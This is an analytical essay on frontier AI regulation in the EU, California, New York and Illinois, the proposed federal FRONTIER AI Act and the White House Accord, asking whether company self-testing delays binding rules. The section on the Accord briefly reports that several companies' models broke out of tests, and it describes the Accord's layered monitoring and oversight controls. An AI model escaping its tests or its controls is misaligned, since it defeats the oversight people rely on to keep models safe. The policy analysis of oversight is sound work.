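| Measure | Status | Must the company assess its own models? | Must it publish? | Outside check | Power to stop a release |
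|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025; voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | Yes | Summaries where necessary; full reports go to the EU's AI Office | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, by its own methods | Yes | None | None |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | No | No | Optional | None |
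| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, by its own methods | Yes | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, by its own methods | Yes | Yearly audit of compliance | None |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, under federal minimum requirements | Yes | Yearly audit; a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
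| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Yes | No promise | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | None |

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers that sign the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promise to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also promise not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and it can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. On paper, Europe has followed the whole sequence that defenders predict,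 though the developer makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

The American state laws turn a company's promises into legal duties. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework says the company will hold back a model above some threshold, releasing that model would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. Illinois gives a developer 30 days to publish a major change and its justification (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published the change and its reasons in time.

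Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Like any compliance audit, this could fail to catch a threshold that is too lenient. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

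SB 813, California's voluntary scheme for designating evaluators, gives the state agency until January 2028 to set its criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation may charge developers market rates, but its payment can't depend on the result.

### The federal proposal

The FRONTIER AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the only one of these American measures with a power to stop a model. It was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* recorded its status in September. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the power would work:

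1. A licensed verifier continually assesses each of the largest developers, with access to unredacted records.
2. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.
3. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding.
4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it takes a fresh finding.
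5. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.

The bill would cover internal use as well as release, and would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, which the state laws leave largely to the companies. A developer that broke an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation.

However, the burden of proof stays with the government, and Alfour objects to this. A company could still sell a model that had crossed its own threshold for biological weapons if nobody could show that a catastrophe was imminent. The verifiers' standard also leaves room for optimism. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a developer that expects its model to cure several diseases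 could justify a lot of risk.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a ban aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Because the bill includes yearly audits, Illinois residents would not lose that protection altogether. But states could no longer impose stricter rules if the federal system proved weak.

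A compulsory test can also leave the release decision entirely with the company. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Such a rule would make releases look official without giving officials control over them.

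### What legislators took out

Two American state legislatures have passed bans on releasing dangerous models, but neither ban became lasting law. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York legislators passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the amended act omits it.

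Audit requirements have done only slightly better. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit, according to *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that New York also initially passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but that the requirement disappeared after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. SB 813 became weaker too. The June version would have created a commission to write safety standards, but the signed law requires an agency to identify existing ones.

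Lawmakers repeatedly kept the self-reports and dropped the stronger parts, which looks like displacement, but the company tests may have had little to do with it. Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. California bills on other subjects also lost their audit requirements, including SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on bias in health care, according to the Assembly committee's staff. Company tests for biological weapons could not have reassured anyone about either problem, so general resistance to audits better explains at least part of the pattern.

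### What companies and trade groups argued

The clearest case of a company using voluntary commitments to seek lighter rules is OpenAI's public letter to Governor Newsom in August 2025. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal agreement, so its existing commitments could have replaced new state duties. Such a request would be expected if voluntary commitments displace binding rules, although OpenAI was relying on arrangements with governments and not on its internal evaluations alone.

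Trade groups argued instead that nobody was ready to do the audits required by Illinois's SB 315. CCIA (2026), an association of communications and technology firms, asked for a veto because of "practical and implementation concerns" about the audits. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) called the audit duty impossible to meet on the proposed timeline. It also objected that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight". The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" in a letter on another California bill.

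If these groups meant what they wrote, better tests and more trained evaluators would weaken their case. The California committee's staff took the Chamber's letter largely at face value and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. Their conclusion supports the preparation view, but a group that dislikes audits for other reasons has a strong incentive to call its objection practical.

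Events in Illinois suggest that legislators can answer the practical objection. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that state senator Curran worried in committee that the bill would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Amendments then set out who could audit and what an audit had to include. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor a week later, and the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

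Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, which counts against the view that internal testing displaces binding rules. Both have large internal testing programmes, so they had the best grounds for arguing that outside audits were unnecessary. They may have had selfish reasons for endorsing it, since a company that already employs evaluators can comply more cheaply than one that doesn't. Anthropic was among those who asked for the amendments, which moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. Its influence may have both clarified the law and delayed it by a year.

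Company testing could still delay audits indirectly. If companies hire most of the qualified people, few are left to work as independent auditors. Trade groups can then cite the shortage to argue against an audit law, even if no company mentions its own tests. SB 813 and proposals to fund independent evaluators are partly attempts to end the shortage.

### The White House Accord

The best evidence that internal evaluations displace binding rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken out of tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control: monitoring by the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an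 independent committee of the board. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the Accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the pact was only "a start". The Accord allows for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. For now, the government has settled for promises from the companies, despite strong pressure to regulate them.

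The Accord does go beyond self-reports by including an outside auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for those controls in place. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before deciding what standards the auditor should apply. The agreement sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

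The Accord also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can perform them, but the Accord does leave this gap. A company could keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor and giving it a month and a narrow question.

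It is harder to show that company testing produced this outcome. Trump had resisted AI regulation for other reasons, including competition with China, and might have preferred self-policing even if the companies had never tested their models. But testing may have made self-policing easier to defend, because the companies could point to their existing teams and published frameworks.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

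Anthropic has described its own policy on testing as preparation. In March 2024 it argued, in a passage quoted by the California committee's staff, that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that companies, governments and academics should first build a prototype and learn from it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the time had come for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. He wanted qualified third parties to test large models for four dangers, including help with biological weapons, and he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high standards.

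Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further, calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

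Illinois's law is a poor fit for the usual form of this charge, which is that big companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. The law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, and if an audit cost $1 million, a company at that limit would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it. The proposed wait would apply first to whichever company was first to build such a model, which could easily be Anthropic.

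The charge is stronger when it is about who defines the danger. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. They object that this leaves out more common harms and lets developers set the agenda. The draft is also weaker than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests. A new airliner may not carry passengers until its maker satisfies the regulator, whereas under the draft a model could be released unless an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, which OpenAI backs, has a similar trigger.

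A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it finds acceptable, so legislators can't judge a bill by whether companies support it. They can instead examine what triggers the bill's requirements, where it sets thresholds and what rules it sets on access. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix the problems testers find. A law shaped to suit the companies would probably keep the testers and leave out that duty.

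### Whether test results reassure people

Tests can make a law seem less urgent only if they reassure people, and the companies evidently hope they will. At the signing of the Accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

Polls suggest that most Americans still want more than the companies' own assurances. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI development. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, 56% would entrust the design of safeguards to independent experts, and 67% had a good impression of independent verification organisations. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it had an interest in finding such support. Public support for rules has survived several years of company testing, but the polls can't show whether testing reduced it, because nobody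 knows what the figures would have been without it.

A randomised survey could measure the effect directly. For example, researchers could describe the same powerful model to two groups of 1,000 people and tell only one group that the model passed its developer's safety tests. If 70% of the uninformed group and 64% of the informed group supported a binding law, the 6-point gap would be nearly three times its standard error of about 2.1 points, and so unlikely to be due to chance. A third group could be told that an outside auditor had confirmed the result. If support were even lower in that group, audits would be more reassuring than company tests, and weak audits would be a greater political danger than weak company tests.

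There is less evidence about investors. Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also set out a path to a value above $2 trillion. The company evidently didn't expect the warning to deter investors, but they might have been reassured by its tests or might simply have expected large profits. Researchers could check whether listed companies' share prices move on the day a surprising safety result appears.

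Officials matter most for this argument, and Sacks's reaction to the Accord shows that at least one official was willing to treat voluntary action as a success. California's legislators were more careful. SB 813 requires the agency to state that its criteria don't amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. An audit under the law is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a company can't end the case with a favourable report.

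### Why the order of events settles little

Companies began testing and publishing frameworks in 2023, states made frameworks compulsory from 2025, and the first audit requirement takes effect in 2028. Defenders of company evaluations can read this as steady progress, and critics can read it as five lost years. Both would expect voluntary tests to come before binding rules, so this sequence gives little reason to prefer either view.

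Whether companies' tests delayed binding rules depends on when the rules would have come without them. Illinois's law requires audits from 2028. If the state would have required them from 2026 had companies never tested their own models, the tests delayed public protection by two years. If it would otherwise have waited until 2030, the tests brought that protection forward by two years. Nobody can observe when the law would have started without the tests.

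Other causes complicate the comparison. The Accord followed a series of accidents, so it is better evidence of how the government responds to accidents than to tests. Illinois is a clearer case because both houses passed SB 315 in May, about two months before the Hugging Face breach. Trump's executive order on reviewing frontier models came in early June, after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. If that finding helped persuade the White House, a company's own test led to government action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026), but neither their reaction nor the dates show what prompted it.

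The wording of the laws fits both views. SB 315 and the FRONTIER AI Act require companies to set thresholds, assess models against them and describe their safeguards, much as the companies' voluntary frameworks do. Defenders can say that legislators would have had nothing to copy without the companies' work. Critics can say that legislators copied it without asking whether companies should choose their own thresholds.

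Records of why negotiators removed particular clauses would be better evidence. If the negotiators who cut audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act wrote that existing company tests made audits unnecessary, that would support the claim that such tests displace binding rules. If they wrote that there were no qualified auditors or settled methods, that would suggest more groundwork could have saved the clauses. Researchers could also brief state legislators, tell a randomly chosen group of them about companies' tests, and compare how that group and the rest vote on audits or bans on release.

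The FRONTIER AI Act may provide a test sooner. By the end of January 2027, the companies that signed the Accord should have auditors, internal standards and, if they meet their aim, a first board review. If opponents of the bill cite those steps to persuade Congress to drop its licensed verifiers or its emergency orders, voluntary checks will have displaced binding ones. But Congress could instead use the auditors' experience to write stricter requirements, in which case the voluntary checks will have helped strengthen binding rules.
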